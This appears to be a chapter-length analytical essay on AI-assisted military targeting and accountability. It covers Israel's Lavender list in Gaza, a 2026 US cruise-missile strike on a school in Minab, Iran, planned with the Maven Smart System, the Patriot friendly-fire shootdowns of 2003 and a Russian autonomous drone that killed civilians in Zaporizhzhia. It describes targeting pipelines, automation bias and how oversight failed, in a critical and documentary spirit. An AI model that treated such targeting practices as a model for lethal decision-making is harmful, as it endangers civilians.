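The army's rules were already permissive when it approved Lavender's list for general use. About two days into the war, the chief of staff told the cabinet that the air force had struck 1,500 targets. According to a newspaper account that Ben Daniel cites, Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu asked why it had not struck 5,000. When told that the army had no more approved targets, he said, "I don't care about targets." B. recalled that in the first week officers barely considered civilian deaths. The army approved Lavender's list about a week later.

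Some of the deadliest methods did not need a program to score people. AURDIP's *Bomb the area, gas the tunnels* reprints an investigation in which a military intelligence source described attacks on commanders hiding in tunnels. The army knew only roughly where the commanders were, so it bombed an area that could extend for hundreds of metres, bringing down apartment buildings on the people inside. David also described analysts lowering their standards because their commander needed to show success.

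A rough calculation suggests how much the rules mattered. One of Abraham's sources gave the example of a house with one militant and ten civilians. Suppose the air force bombs 1,000 such houses, killing everyone inside, and Lavender is wrong about one target in ten. The strikes kill 900 militants and 10,100 civilians. Of those civilians, 1,100 die in houses where Lavender marked the wrong man, and 9,000 die in houses where it was right. Officers who caught every error and cancelled those strikes would have prevented about 11% of the civilian deaths, and the rest would have been within the rules. The figures are only illustrative, but they show why people debating Lavender's accuracy can overlook most of the harm.

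Ben Daniel accepts that the intention came first, but he argues that Israel could not have carried it out on this scale without AI. By 10 November 2023 the army said it had attacked 15,000 targets, more than twice as many as in the whole 51-day war of 2014. Ben Daniel probably overstates the need for AI, since air forces destroyed cities long before they had it. His claim that the software made mass bombing look like thousands of separate, legally defensible decisions is more convincing. An officer who approved one name at a time had little occasion to object to the bombing as a whole.

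So the rules and the pressure from above probably account for most of the civilian deaths, while the software removed a shortage of targets that would have limited the damage. It also removed work analysts used to do. In his book on target machines, the commander calls people a "bottleneck", which is fair if the aim is speed. But an analyst who spends days establishing who a man is and who lives with him has more chance to notice a mistake, or to decide he wants no part in the strike.

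B. said that the permitted number of civilian deaths fell from 15 to five after a week and later rose again. By April 2024, according to the officers, the army was no longer mass-producing junior targets, partly because of American pressure. By then most homes had also been damaged or destroyed and most people had fled, so the tracking programs worked less well. An officer called E. said that the main reason for stopping was to save bombs for a possible war with Hezbollah in Lebanon. He also said that the mass bombing of junior militants lasted only a week or two, which is hard to reconcile with the army's approval of the list after about two weeks. None of the officers suggested that their own doubts contributed to these changes.

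## The 2026 strike on a school in Minab, Iran

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, American cruise missiles destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a city near the Strait of Hormuz, killing more than 150 people, most of them children. An American intelligence analyst had noted in 2019 that the building was a school, but the armed forces' official target database still listed it as a military site. Officers planned the first day's attacks with the Maven Smart System, software that suggests targets and ranks them by importance. Unlike the Israeli army in Gaza, which lacked information about whom its strikes had killed, the United States had correct information about the target before it attacked.

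### The morning of the strike

The school shared a walled compound with an Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps naval base, and its building had once been part of the base. Satellite images described in The Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* show a wall between the two from 2015 and separate entrances by early 2016. A play area appears on Google Earth from 2017. The school had a website with photographs of girls at work and play, according to Reuters' *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence*.

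Bombs began to fall on Tehran at about 9:40 that morning. The news agency AP, which later used videos and interviews to reconstruct the day, reports that the school's staff decided to send the children home and phoned their parents. One father came for his ten-year-old son and offered a lift to two relatives, aged six and seven, who said their own father was on his way. Ten minutes after leaving with his son, he heard the explosions. He ran back and eventually made out two burned bodies that he believes were the two relatives.

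According to Airwars (2026), a London group that records civilian deaths, the provincial governor said the strike happened at 10:45, but a teacher who survived it said it happened at about 11:16. At either time, the war had been going on for at least an hour and parents were already arriving. A Red Crescent doctor said that staff had moved some of the children into the prayer room after the first missile hit, and that the second missile hit that room.

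Eight munitions experts told the Post that a video showed a Tomahawk, a cruise missile that the US Navy fires, hitting a building near the school. Neither Iran nor Israel has Tomahawks, though President Trump suggested that Iran might have fired the missiles. Cohen reported for CNN, in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, that the US military's own first checks also pointed to an American strike. The US government has still not formally accepted responsibility. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, has testified only that the incident "correlated" with an American attack.

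### The number of dead

Published death tolls range from 156 to 182. A United Nations fact-finding mission put the toll at 157, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

| Source of the figure | Dead | Details |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital doctors, on the day | At least 108 | An estimate of the bodies they had, which they called a likely undercount |
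| Iranian state media | 168, 175 or 182 | AP cites 168 dead, The Washington Post at least 175, and Cohen 168 children and 14 adults |
| Minab's prosecutor, in April | 156 | 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a driver, a pharmacy technician and a fetus |
| Airwars | 157 to 168 | 157 people identified by name, including 123 children |
| UN fact-finding mission | 157 | Including 123 children |

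The most reliable death toll is probably close to 157. An Iranian parliamentary spokesman said that rescuers could not at first identify about 40% of the bodies, which may explain why the early counts were too high. The prosecutor later lowered the official figure from 168 to 156. A government inventing victims would have had little reason to lower the count. Airwars looked for independent confirmation of each name on the prosecutor's list, though many of its sources were Iranian news outlets. Iran's footballers still wore "#168" pins when they arrived at the World Cup that summer.

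### From a database to a commander's approval

A site in Iran becomes an American target in several steps, which the Post pieced together from officials and former officials:

1. **Database.** The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), the Pentagon's own intelligence service, keeps a database of thousands of possible targets. Each has a number and an agency responsible for keeping its entry up to date.
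2. **Maven.** The software combines intelligence with data from satellites, drones and other sensors. It suggests targets, gives their coordinates and ranks them.
3. **Approval.** Staff nominate targets, legal advisers review them and a commander approves them, usually a three-star general or admiral.
4. **Strike and assessment.** A ship or aircraft attacks, and AI tools help to evaluate the result.

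Maven can also identify the unit best placed to attack and propose a route and a weapon, according to Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. It grew out of the Pentagon's Project Maven, started in 2017. Google was an early partner but withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and the data company Palantir took over, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* By 2026 the American version ran partly on Claude, Anthropic's AI model. Anthropic was then in a legal dispute with the government over the company's refusal to let Claude be used in fully autonomous weapons or for domestic mass surveillance. The restriction on autonomous weapons would not have prevented the Minab strike, because people had to approve the targets.

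The system was fast. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that American and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 within a month. Even at a rate of one such mistake per thousand targets, planners would have made 13 in the first month.

The database at the start of this process was much less modern than Maven, dating from the 1980s and still depending heavily on manual data entry. Its automated replacement is years late, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarizes a Los Angeles Times investigation. Commanders can request target vetting, an additional check of whether the intelligence behind a target is accurate. A former senior intelligence official thought it unthinkable to skip vetting on the first day of a campaign, but it is unclear whether Central Command requested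 it.

### The 2019 note

In 2019 an analyst noticed changes at the Minab site and flagged them in a digital intelligence tool. The tool had no link to the official target database, so the note never reached the commanders. Other staff reviewed the building several times in the following years, but none corrected its entry. A US official told AP that the people who developed targets did not know the building was a school.

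It is still unclear who was responsible for making the correction. A person familiar with the process told the Post that it was probably the job of either Central Command's intelligence staff or the DIA. The New York Times' *US at fault in strike on Shajarah Tayyebeh school in Iran* adds that many officers would have been responsible for verifying the data. Such shared responsibility had also let Oklahoma's prison staff execute a man with the wrong drug.

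Sources disagree about what the military thought it was bombing. One told the Post that the building was on the target list as a factory, while another knew only of an arms depot in the same area. Most later reports describe the target as a Guard naval facility. These descriptions may refer to different buildings in the compound, since the missiles hit at least five.

The analyst's observation about the building was routine and correct, and making it did not require being near Minab or feeling anything about the children. A working link between two computer systems might have been enough to save the school.

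### Warnings and missing specialists

The people planning the attack had another reason to doubt the target. According to Cohen, senior commanders bypassed database warnings that intelligence on possible Iranian targets was badly out of date. Two of his sources said the commanders did this for "expediency", in a rush to provide targets at the start of the war, and that the decision contributed directly to the strike on the school.

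A warning that an entry is old is much weaker than a note that a building is a school. If hundreds of targets carried the same warning, it would have done little to help a commander identify which of them were dangerous to bomb. But old information can be checked, and the United States had chosen when the war would begin. If comparing old and new photographs of a site and looking it up online takes two hours, 50 analysts could check 1,000 targets in a 40-hour week. Planners added hundreds of sites in the final weeks, so time may have been short, but the start of the war was the easiest time to make such checks.

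According to EconoTimes, Bloomberg reported that specialists in civilian harm did not assess the site before the strike, and linked their absence partly to staff cuts. A former Pentagon official told AP that the bombing followed naturally from those cuts and from Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's emphasis on lethality. Wes Bryant, who had worked at the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, said the cuts stopped its work updating the no-strike lists, which record protected places such as schools and hospitals.

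This evidence suggests but doesn't prove that a fully staffed office would have saved the school. The analyst's note had been in the wrong system since 2019, and the no-strike list was already out of date when Bryant worked there. Still, a larger staff would have had a better chance of noticing the school before February 2026, and someone whose job was to ask about civilians would have had less reason than a rushed targeting officer to ignore a warning.

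### The dispute over AI's role

The case that AI contributed to the strike comes mainly from people involved in the internal review, who spoke to Bloomberg. They said Maven included the school among its recommended targets for the first day because military records still labelled it a Guard facility. They also said that some Central Command personnel trusted Maven's recommendations too much, and that the system had reduced work on target lists from hours to minutes.

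Officials say that Maven doesn't select targets. "Humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot," Cooper said in March. David Petraeus, a retired general, said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision at Minab. Former officials interviewed for Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* blamed people for the error.

Both accounts can be true, because a person can approve a target that software has recommended. Cooper's answer matters for deciding whom to hold responsible, but it doesn't show how carefully anyone checked the target.

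Maven probably didn't create the original mistake. The United States had been drawing up targets in Iran for decades, and a former senior defence official told the Post he would be surprised if the site had not already been on a list. The Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US' strike on the Minab school in Iran* cites New York Times reporting that planners did not necessarily use Maven's Claude-powered functions for this strike. American forces had also made this kind of error before they had the software, when they bombed a school near Raqqa in 2017.

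Maven could still have made the error harder to catch. An old label looks more authoritative once software has attached exact coordinates and a priority to it, and an officer may reasonably assume that someone has already checked the target. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) argues that asking whether an AI mistook a school for a base is too narrow, because AI can amplify existing failures by changing how people exercise judgement. That account fits the reported facts better than a rogue program or a purely human blunder. A planner who spent hours on each list might have looked at a recent photograph, though several slower reviews had also missed the error.

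Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general who led Project Maven in its early years, held the command responsible. He told the Los Angeles Times that nothing excused a failure to verify intelligence. He also said that targeting had declined as a career during two decades of counterterrorism, and that he could barely find people for the work in 2017. If he is right, the military was using software to speed up targeting when it had too few skilled people to check the results.

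Advocates of AI targeting argue that it should eventually reduce civilian deaths. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an Airwars investigation of early experiments in Somalia, found no evidence that it had done so there. Civilian harm rose after the technology arrived, but this doesn't prove that Maven caused the increase, since the pace and rules of a bombing campaign can change at the same time as its software.

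### The damage assessment without a third phase

The sailors who launch a Tomahawk normally fire at coordinates and don't watch the target, so the military depends on its battle damage assessment to learn what it hit. Within a week, analysts had completed the first two phases, which covered basic questions such as whether the missiles had hit and damaged the intended target. The findings indicated that the United States was responsible. In the third phase, analysts, usually from the DIA, review all the relevant imagery and intelligence to determine what happened and how the strike affected the wider mission. Nobody had ordered this phase by early July, which Cohen's sources called unprecedented for such a noteworthy strike.

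A US official defended the decision to Cohen. He said the incident plainly needed a thorough investigation by people independent of Central Command and of any agency that might have had a role in the strike, so the investigation replaced the third phase. His point about independence is fair for the DIA in particular, because it maintained the database and may have been responsible for the outdated entry. But another source said both reviews could have gone ahead at the same time, and the DIA's analysis could have served as evidence without deciding who was to blame.

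Cohen's sources offered a less flattering explanation. In 2025 a third-phase DIA assessment found that American strikes on Iranian nuclear sites had not "obliterated" Iran's capabilities, contrary to Trump's claim. The finding became public and angered Hegseth and the White House, and the agency's director later lost his job. The DIA had begun that assessment without an express request from Central Command because it assumed the work was part of its usual role. After Minab, nobody asked for a third-phase assessment and the DIA did not carry one out. The sources are anonymous and may have their own grievances, but it would be natural for an agency to become more cautious after losing its director in this way.

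The Pentagon gave the main investigation to an unnamed general from outside Central Command, and investigators interviewed service members involved in the strike. Central Command then "locked down" what they had learned and let only a handful of officers see the details. American forces were still bombing Iran, and officers choosing new targets could not read what their colleagues had said about the school. A military can reasonably keep witnesses' names secret while it decides whether to punish anyone, but the American military could still have circulated a short warning about the database without naming anybody.

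One of CNN's sources said officials "knew within days" what the immediate cause was, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*. NPR's Brumfiel and Hurt (2026) were nearly as quick, using commercial satellite images on 4 March to suggest in *Satellite imagery shows strike that destroyed Iranian school was more extensive* that outdated targeting information might be to blame.

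### The delayed report

In early March, 46 Senate Democrats demanded an explanation, and on 12 March more than 120 House Democrats asked whether Maven had helped to identify the school as a target, as Air Force Times reports. The general submitted an initial version of his report in April, but Central Command kept it. An official told CNN that the report needed more work because the failures went back years and involved several layers of possible missteps.

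Lawmakers publicly demanded the findings again on 13 July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). About two dozen Democratic senators wrote to Hegseth and Cooper that nothing justified withholding an unclassified account. Most of the pressure came from Democrats, but Mike Rounds, a Republican on the Senate's armed services and intelligence committees, told AP that Congress had received too little information. Trump said that he had not read the report and added, "I don't think it was us."

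On 13 October Representative Jason Crow asked Hegseth to give a release date by 26 October. Two days later Bloomberg reported that senior Pentagon officials planned to hold the report until after the midterm elections on 3 November. The Pentagon had apparently still not published the report by early December. The military had taken less than three weeks to admit that its 2021 strike in Kabul had killed an innocent family.

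Unlike in Kabul, reporters could not quickly reach the site. Iran kept most foreign journalists out and shut down the internet on the first day. A resident told AP that victims' families feared retribution for speaking, while the state turned the children into symbols for its propaganda. So the Iranian government obstructed some of the best witnesses against the United States. By September, AP had reported from the ruins in an article The Philadelphia Inquirer ran as *Families grieve in the ruins of an Iranian school* (2026).

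The UN mission published its conclusions while the Pentagon withheld its own. The mission found that two cruise missiles had hit the school and, EconoTimes reports, saw reasonable grounds for treating the attack as the war crime of directing an attack at a civilian object. The war crime finding is harder to defend than the death toll, because an officer who sincerely mistakes a school for a naval base does not mean to attack a school. The Asser Institute argues that the failure to take precautions was so obvious, and its result so foreseeable, that it would be hard to argue that the targeting staff had not at least consciously accepted the risk. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argues more cautiously that the use of outdated intelligence shows a failure to take all feasible precautions.

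If commanders ignored warnings to save time, as CNN reported, the legal case against them is much stronger than the case against an analyst who believed the database. But they may have known only that the intelligence was old, not that children might be in the building. The withheld interviews are probably the best evidence of what they knew.

### Changes to Maven and target review

The armed forces did not wait for the report to be published before changing their methods. Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir made dozens of changes to the software, according to a Bloomberg report from September that The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* summarizes. They also strengthened the procedures for reviewing and refreshing planned targets. The main changes correspond only partly to the reported failures:

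| Reported failure | Reported change | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| The 2019 note never reached the target database | Maven can reassess intelligence and flag inconsistencies | Maven cannot correct the official databases |
| Commanders passed over warnings of old intelligence | Staff must review and refresh planned targets more thoroughly before approval | Commanders still make the decision, perhaps under the same pressure for speed |
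| Civilian-harm specialists did not assess the site | Analysts get more public information on civilian activity and software help in telling civilian from military buildings | Software may not challenge a commander as a specialist could |
| Some staff trusted Maven too much | Maven has more checks built in | Staff may trust the improved system even more |

These changes could save lives. A program that compared the target list with ordinary online maps would have had a good chance of finding the Minab school, and it could repeat the comparison every day. But the evidence so far consists only of descriptions of the changes, and the military has published no test of how many wrongly labelled buildings the new version finds.

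The benefit also depends on what commanders do with the time they save. Suppose that 20 of every 1,000 proposed targets have the wrong label and that analysts working alone catch 60% of them, so eight get through. The new software catches 80%. If analysts keep checking as carefully as before, and they and the software miss different things, one or two remain. If analysts stop checking whatever the software has not flagged, four remain. If the commander also doubles the number of targets, the total returns to eight. The figures are invented, but they show how less checking and more targets can cancel out the benefit of more accurate software.

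All of the software changes are single-loop learning, because they help the military hit its intended targets without changing its aim of striking very large numbers of them quickly. The stricter review before approval comes closest to double-loop learning. If commanders have accepted fewer strikes, or a slower start to the next war, in return for greater certainty, they have changed a priority as well as a procedure, but there is no public sign of this. In March, three weeks after the strike and before the outside general had submitted his findings, the Pentagon made Maven a formal programme with long-term status.

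Hudson (2026), in *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule*, proposes a more demanding measure, a rule requiring a pause, an independent audit and a public accounting after grave civilian harm. He points out that no such rule exists. It would be double-loop learning if commanders had to obey it during a war, because it would put finding the cause of a disaster ahead of keeping up the pace. But an enemy could use the pause to recover, and might have reason to exaggerate civilian deaths or put more civilians at risk to trigger one. Limiting the pause to strikes based on the same kind of intelligence would reduce this danger but not remove it.

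Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, made the broadest criticism, telling O'Connor that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory". Nine months after the attack began, Iran was still striking American forces and oil tankers. An institution engaged in double-loop learning would ask whether 13,000 targets in a month was a sensible goal, regardless of whether one of them was a school. The war's poor results might lead the Pentagon to ask that question sooner than the deaths in Minab would.

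Outsiders may find it harder to judge whether the changes have worked. *Pentagon Has Not Disclosed Most US Strikes on Iran* (DeCamp, 2026), published on a site that opposes the war, summarizes an NBC News report that the military had not announced most of its strikes over the previous two months. Journalists can still find bomb damage on satellite images if they know where to look.

### Whether more witnesses would have helped

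Before the strike, a US analyst had noticed the problem and written a note, which was a kind of objection, but it was not passed on successfully. More reviewers at the start would have helped only if they had looked at new evidence instead of the same old entry. Several officers had already reviewed the building, but according to Semafor, reviewers who relied on outdated information and did not compare old and new photographs would have had little reason to doubt the target.

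A drone crew watching the school in Minab that morning might have seen small children and parents in the yard and called off the strike, as drone operators in Mosul twice did when civilians came into view. But the crew might also have misread what it saw, as the team in Kabul did. Cars hurrying in and out of a Guard compound on the first day of a war could easily have looked military. Keeping a drone over each of 1,000 targets would also have been difficult in a country with air defences.

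Being closer to the strike would have added little to what the military knew afterward. It had evidence almost immediately that the site of the school had been hit, and it understood the likely cause within days. Hundreds of Iranians had seen the bodies, but none of them could make Central Command publish anything. None of the reporting describes a sailor, analyst or commander who refused further work because of the strike. Some insiders did talk to journalists, mainly about the bypassed warnings and the missing review, and much of what the public knows about those failures comes from them. It is unknown whether guilt, professional pride or office politics motivated them.

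A simpler safeguard would have been to require a named person to examine a current photograph and search for the site on public maps before any commander could approve a fixed target from an expired entry. That person would not need to be in Iran or to suffer afterwards. The strike came on the first day of a war that the United States had planned for weeks, so there would have been time for this check.

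## Patriot missiles in 2003 and Russian autonomous drones in 2026

At Minab, software proposed a target and a commander approved it. US Army Patriot crews had much less to decide when their missiles killed three British and American airmen in 2003, and nobody was steering the Russian drone that killed three Ukrainian civilians in July 2026. British and American officials investigated the airmen's deaths for more than a year, and the Army changed some of its methods. There is no public sign of a Russian inquiry into the civilians' deaths. The drone was more automated than Patriot, but the airmen, unlike the civilians, were also on the same side as the people who killed them.

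### How Patriot identified a target

Patriot is a ground-based system that shoots down aircraft and missiles. Its radar tracks an object, and its computer classifies the object by flight path and other characteristics. Patriot also sends an electronic "identification friend or foe" (IFF) query, which a friendly aircraft should answer with a code.

What the crew could do after that depended on the system's operating mode, as Hawley (2017) explains in *Patriot Wars*. Hawley, an Army engineering psychologist, had by then worked with Patriot for more than 35 years. In semi-automatic mode the system waits for an operator to authorize each shot, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. The automatic mode came from Safeguard, an earlier system for destroying nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot worked at much lower altitudes, where friendly aircraft also flew, and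 Hawley says its software was too "brittle" to handle ambiguous cases reliably.

When Patriot entered service in 1984, crews were told not to use its automatic mode. The Army came to rely on that mode after crews used it against Iraqi Scuds in the 1991 Gulf War. Ballistic missiles arrive too quickly for people to work through every step of an interception themselves.

### The shootdowns of March and April 2003

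Early on 23 March 2003, local time, a Royal Air Force Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the British inquiry, a symbol on a nearby Patriot crew's screen indicated that an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar, was coming straight at them. They queried it and got no reply, because the Tornado's identification friend or foe (IFF) system had a fault that its crew didn't know about. The Patriot crew had about one minute to decide. They fired, as their rules allowed, and killed Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams.

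Two days later a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16. The pilot mistook the battery for an enemy one and destroyed it with a missile, but nobody was hurt.

As a quick correction, commanders had meanwhile ordered units to keep their launchers on standby, so that someone could take a second look before anything fired, but they left Patriot in automatic mode. On 2 April, radar interference caused the system to report a ballistic missile that did not exist. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." According to Hawley, the director only wanted to prepare, and either did not know or forgot that the batteries under him were in automatic mode. The first available launcher fired. The missile searched for the nonexistent target, found a US Navy F/A-18 instead and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

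The Army learned something from the Tornado shootdown within days and put a person back into the process. This did not save White, because that person did not understand how the machine would respond to the order.

### What the inquiries changed

The British board of inquiry worked alongside the American investigators. It had the wreckage, the flight recorder and statements from witnesses in both countries, and it found eight contributory factors. The computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile were very broad because they covered types from all over the world, not just those Iraq might have. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could not see the wider picture of the airspace. The Army had trained the crew to react quickly and trust the system. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as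 its path changed.

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance across the whole invasion. The system fired at 11 targets, of which nine were Iraqi ballistic missiles and two were friendly aircraft. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties and some 60 Patriot units were deployed, so the board estimated that the system had millions of chances to mistake a friend for an enemy. With two million chances, a fatal error rate of one in a million would bring down two friendly aircraft. Patriot could therefore identify almost every aircraft correctly and still be dangerous for its operators to rely on.

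The Army had plenty of warning. The IFF equipment had performed badly in many exercises, and the board was "puzzled" that nobody had properly fixed it. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) quotes an Army briefing that acknowledged the problem and advised crews to operate the system manually. Hawley had written a paper in 1992 on the dangers of relying on automation in air defence. It had no effect at the time, but after the shootdowns a specialist on the Army's investigating team told him that he had predicted everything that happened.

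After White's death the Air Force, which controls Patriot units in the field, took away their authority to fire on their own initiative, even in self-defence. This was a real change of priorities that put the safety of friendly aircraft ahead of speed, although it was easier to make because Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles. The Army accepted that the system could be wrong, added oversight of firing decisions and taught crews how to question the computer's classifications.

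Training and test results changed much less. In 2017 Hawley wrote that training was still too short and that the Army still moved operators on before they became proficient. Tests of new Patriot software still produced mistakes like those of 2003, particularly in unexpected situations. *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of military software accidents, traces the problem to how the Pentagon buys software. Soldiers try it only when it is nearly finished, and by then it is too late or too expensive to change the basic design.

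### The moral crumple zone

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) suggests why institutions might learn the wrong lesson from such accidents. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish argues that the nearest human operator can similarly absorb the blame for an automated system's failure, which protects the system. Her first example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Newspapers blamed the operators, who had shut off pumps they should have left running. But the control room had no direct gauge of the cooling water in a vital tank, so the operators were working from misleading information.

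The inquiry into White's death fits this pattern fairly well. An Army board recommended formally reprimanding the tactical director for not aborting the missile in flight. Hawley thought this was unfair hindsight, since the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. According to NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, the public summary included a finding that soldiers had violated launch procedures but no explanation of why the batteries had mistaken the jet for a missile. White's father, who had flown in combat in Vietnam, told Ricks (2004) in *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* that he did not hold the young soldiers personally responsible.

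The inquiries into the Tornado shootdown did not mainly blame the operators. DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command found no negligence by the Patriot crew. The British board spread the responsibility over software, rules, training and airspace planning, and the Defense Science Board also concentrated on equipment and procedures. The Army's follow-up began as a study of whether operators were vigilant enough and ended by warning against blaming them too much.

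Elish's idea therefore describes some of the official response to Patriot but not most of it. It may be more accurate about manufacturers, who are even further from the accident than the commanders. *Machine Failing* examines the Pentagon's report on the USS Vincennes, an American cruiser that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. The 153-page report refers to the captain more than 70 times but never mentions RCA, which developed the ship's combat system.

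Operators may not share the public's view of their responsibility. *Don't blame me* (2026), a study of people overseeing drones with AI support, suggests that participants treated the AI as a moral agent. An operator who did so in wartime might wrongly assume that the software had already considered whether a strike was right, and then take the blame for it.

### The drone at Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026 a small Russian drone resembling a model aeroplane flew into Zaporizhzhia, a city in south-eastern Ukraine. Kramer (2026) reports in the *New York Times* article *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* that Russian operators had programmed it to fly to a particular gas station. Once it was close, it chose its own target, most likely the propane tanks. It hit a wall before reaching its target and exploded, killing Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student who was running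 away, and two men whom Moffett (2026), in *Faster, not wiser*, names as Oleksiy Svirin, 41, and Roman Karpiy, 48.

The Ukrainians who examined the wreckage found no antenna, so nobody could have steered the drone by radio or watched through its camera. It carried a Jetson Orin, a small computer made by Nvidia that costs a few hundred dollars. The computer held terrain images for following landmarks and software trained to recognize certain objects.

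Most of this account comes from Ukrainian officers and investigators, who are not neutral, but there is physical evidence for it. They showed reporters two similar drones they had recovered, and Nvidia confirmed from photographs that the computer was a Jetson Orin. The Russians had not encrypted it, so the investigators could read which objects the drone was looking for, though we have only their word for what they read.

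### Whether it was the first such case

Kateryna Bondar, of the Washington think tank CSIS, told Kramer that this would be the first documented case of a Russian drone with such a system killing civilians. Moffett, a scholar who has written a book on military AI, calls it the first reported use of killer robots against civilians by anyone.

Bondar's version is better supported. Earlier cases may have gone unnoticed, since this one nearly did. On the day of the attack, KP.UA's *РФ знову атакувала АЗС у Запоріжжі* ("Russia again attacked a gas station in Zaporizhzhia") reported one woman dead and ten people injured. The role of AI in the deaths became public only seven weeks later.

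Autonomous drones had probably killed people before. SOFX's *Ukraine's AI-Powered Terminator Drones Made First Killings Without Human Control* quotes the head of a Ukrainian drone company as saying that ten AI-controlled drones killed Russian soldiers in a one-off test about two years earlier.

The philosopher Robert Sparrow, who wants a ban on autonomous weapons, questions whether the Zaporizhzhia drone was fully autonomous. In Jacobin's *The Killer AI Robots Are Already Here* (2026), he points out that people had chosen the gas station and the kind of object to hit. Israel's Harpy, a drone that circles until it detects an air-defence radar and then crashes into it, has long had a similar ability. The Russian drone was an autonomous weapon by the usual definition, although its operators had left it very little to choose.

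They had also made the worst decision themselves when they sent an armed drone to a civilian gas station. Moffett thinks that treating all fuel canisters as targets was probably a war crime. No soldier had meant Patriot to attack a British jet, and its computer made the initial misidentification. In that sense Patriot contributed more to the airmen's deaths than the drone did to those in Zaporizhzhia, even though only Patriot had a crew.

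### Who saw the result

The pilot of an ordinary camera drone would have watched the gas station until the moment of impact and might have seen Bubynets running. The people who launched this drone could not have seen any of this unless they had another aircraft overhead. They could have read about the casualties in the Ukrainian news, but only if they looked for it.

Ukrainian officials believe that Russia was testing the weapon. If so, the engineers would presumably ask why the drone had hit a wall and try to make it better at flying around buildings. They would not count the deaths of three people beside the wall against the software if the software was meant to blow up propane tanks at a working gas station.

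Ukrainian air-defence officers and a forensic team investigated the deaths, and foreign reporters made their findings widely known. The Ukrainians had the wreckage and the code, but unlike the British board, they could not question the people who had fired the weapon. They still don't know why Russia chose gas stations for its tests. Their findings could help them protect other gas stations but give them no influence over Russian targeting.

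### Whose deaths lead to an inquiry

A direct comparison between the two countries can't settle whether automation or the victims' standing made the difference. Russia was attacking the gas station on purpose, and the attack is still recent. The British published their findings on the Tornado after 14 months, and the Americans took more than 20 months to release theirs on White. It is more informative to compare cases within the American armed forces:

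| Case | Who or what chose the target | Victims | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Afghanistan, 2002 | A pilot | Four Canadian soldiers | An inquiry and a reprimand |
| Nasiriyah, Iraq, 2003 | Pilots | US Marines | A published investigation |
| Patriot, 2003 | Largely software | Three British and American airmen | Several inquiries, new firing rules and changes to training |
| Airstrikes in Iraq and Syria, 2014–18 | Mostly officers | Civilians | One site visit in 1,311 assessments |
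| Minab, 2026 | Officers using Maven | More than 150 people, mostly children | An unpublished investigation and changes to software and target review |

In the Afghan case, the pilot attacked after an air controller told him to hold fire. He received a reprimand and a fine and lost his permission to fly Air Force aircraft, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Pilot reprimanded, fined in friendly fire incident*. At Nasiriyah, an aircraft fired on a company of Marines, and investigators found that the pilots had acted appropriately given the information they had (U.S. Air Force's *Friendly fire investigation findings released* (2004)). After the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an American jet in December 2024, the Navy also investigated and released its findings (TWZ's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released*).

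The deaths of American and allied personnel led to serious investigations, whether a pilot or a computer had picked the target. Civilian deaths usually did not, even when people had picked the targets without automation. These well-known cases are not a random sample, but they suggest that the victim's status predicts an inquiry better than the degree of automation does. The main exceptions are Minab and the Vincennes, where the United States investigated the deaths of foreign civilians. Both disasters killed so many people, and so publicly, that it could hardly have ignored them.

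Standing probably matters for several reasons. The airmen's governments had access to American commanders. A British minister told Parliament that Patriot's rules had not been robust enough (Hansard, 2004), and the board asked British liaison officers at Central Command to follow up on the American response. Investigators also knew exactly who had died and could examine the wreckage, which is seldom possible when a family dies under a collapsed house in enemy territory. The American military also had a selfish reason to act, because pilots were already afraid to fly near Patriot batteries and an air campaign cannot last long if its pilots fear their own side's missiles.

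Even so, the airmen's standing did not lead the Army to act on the earlier warnings about the danger to friendly pilots, or to lengthen its training much after the airmen died. Longer training and a new way of buying software would have cost far more than an inquiry.

Automation had a more limited effect, which was to restrict what an inquiry could find out. Investigators could ask the Patriot crews what they had seen and meant to do. Without the tactical director's explanation, his words on 2 April would have looked like an order to fire. If an American autonomous weapon killed a British soldier, Britain could demand the software and the launch orders, but there might be no operator who had seen the target and could explain the decision to attack it.

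## The proposal to let machines do the killing and keep the record

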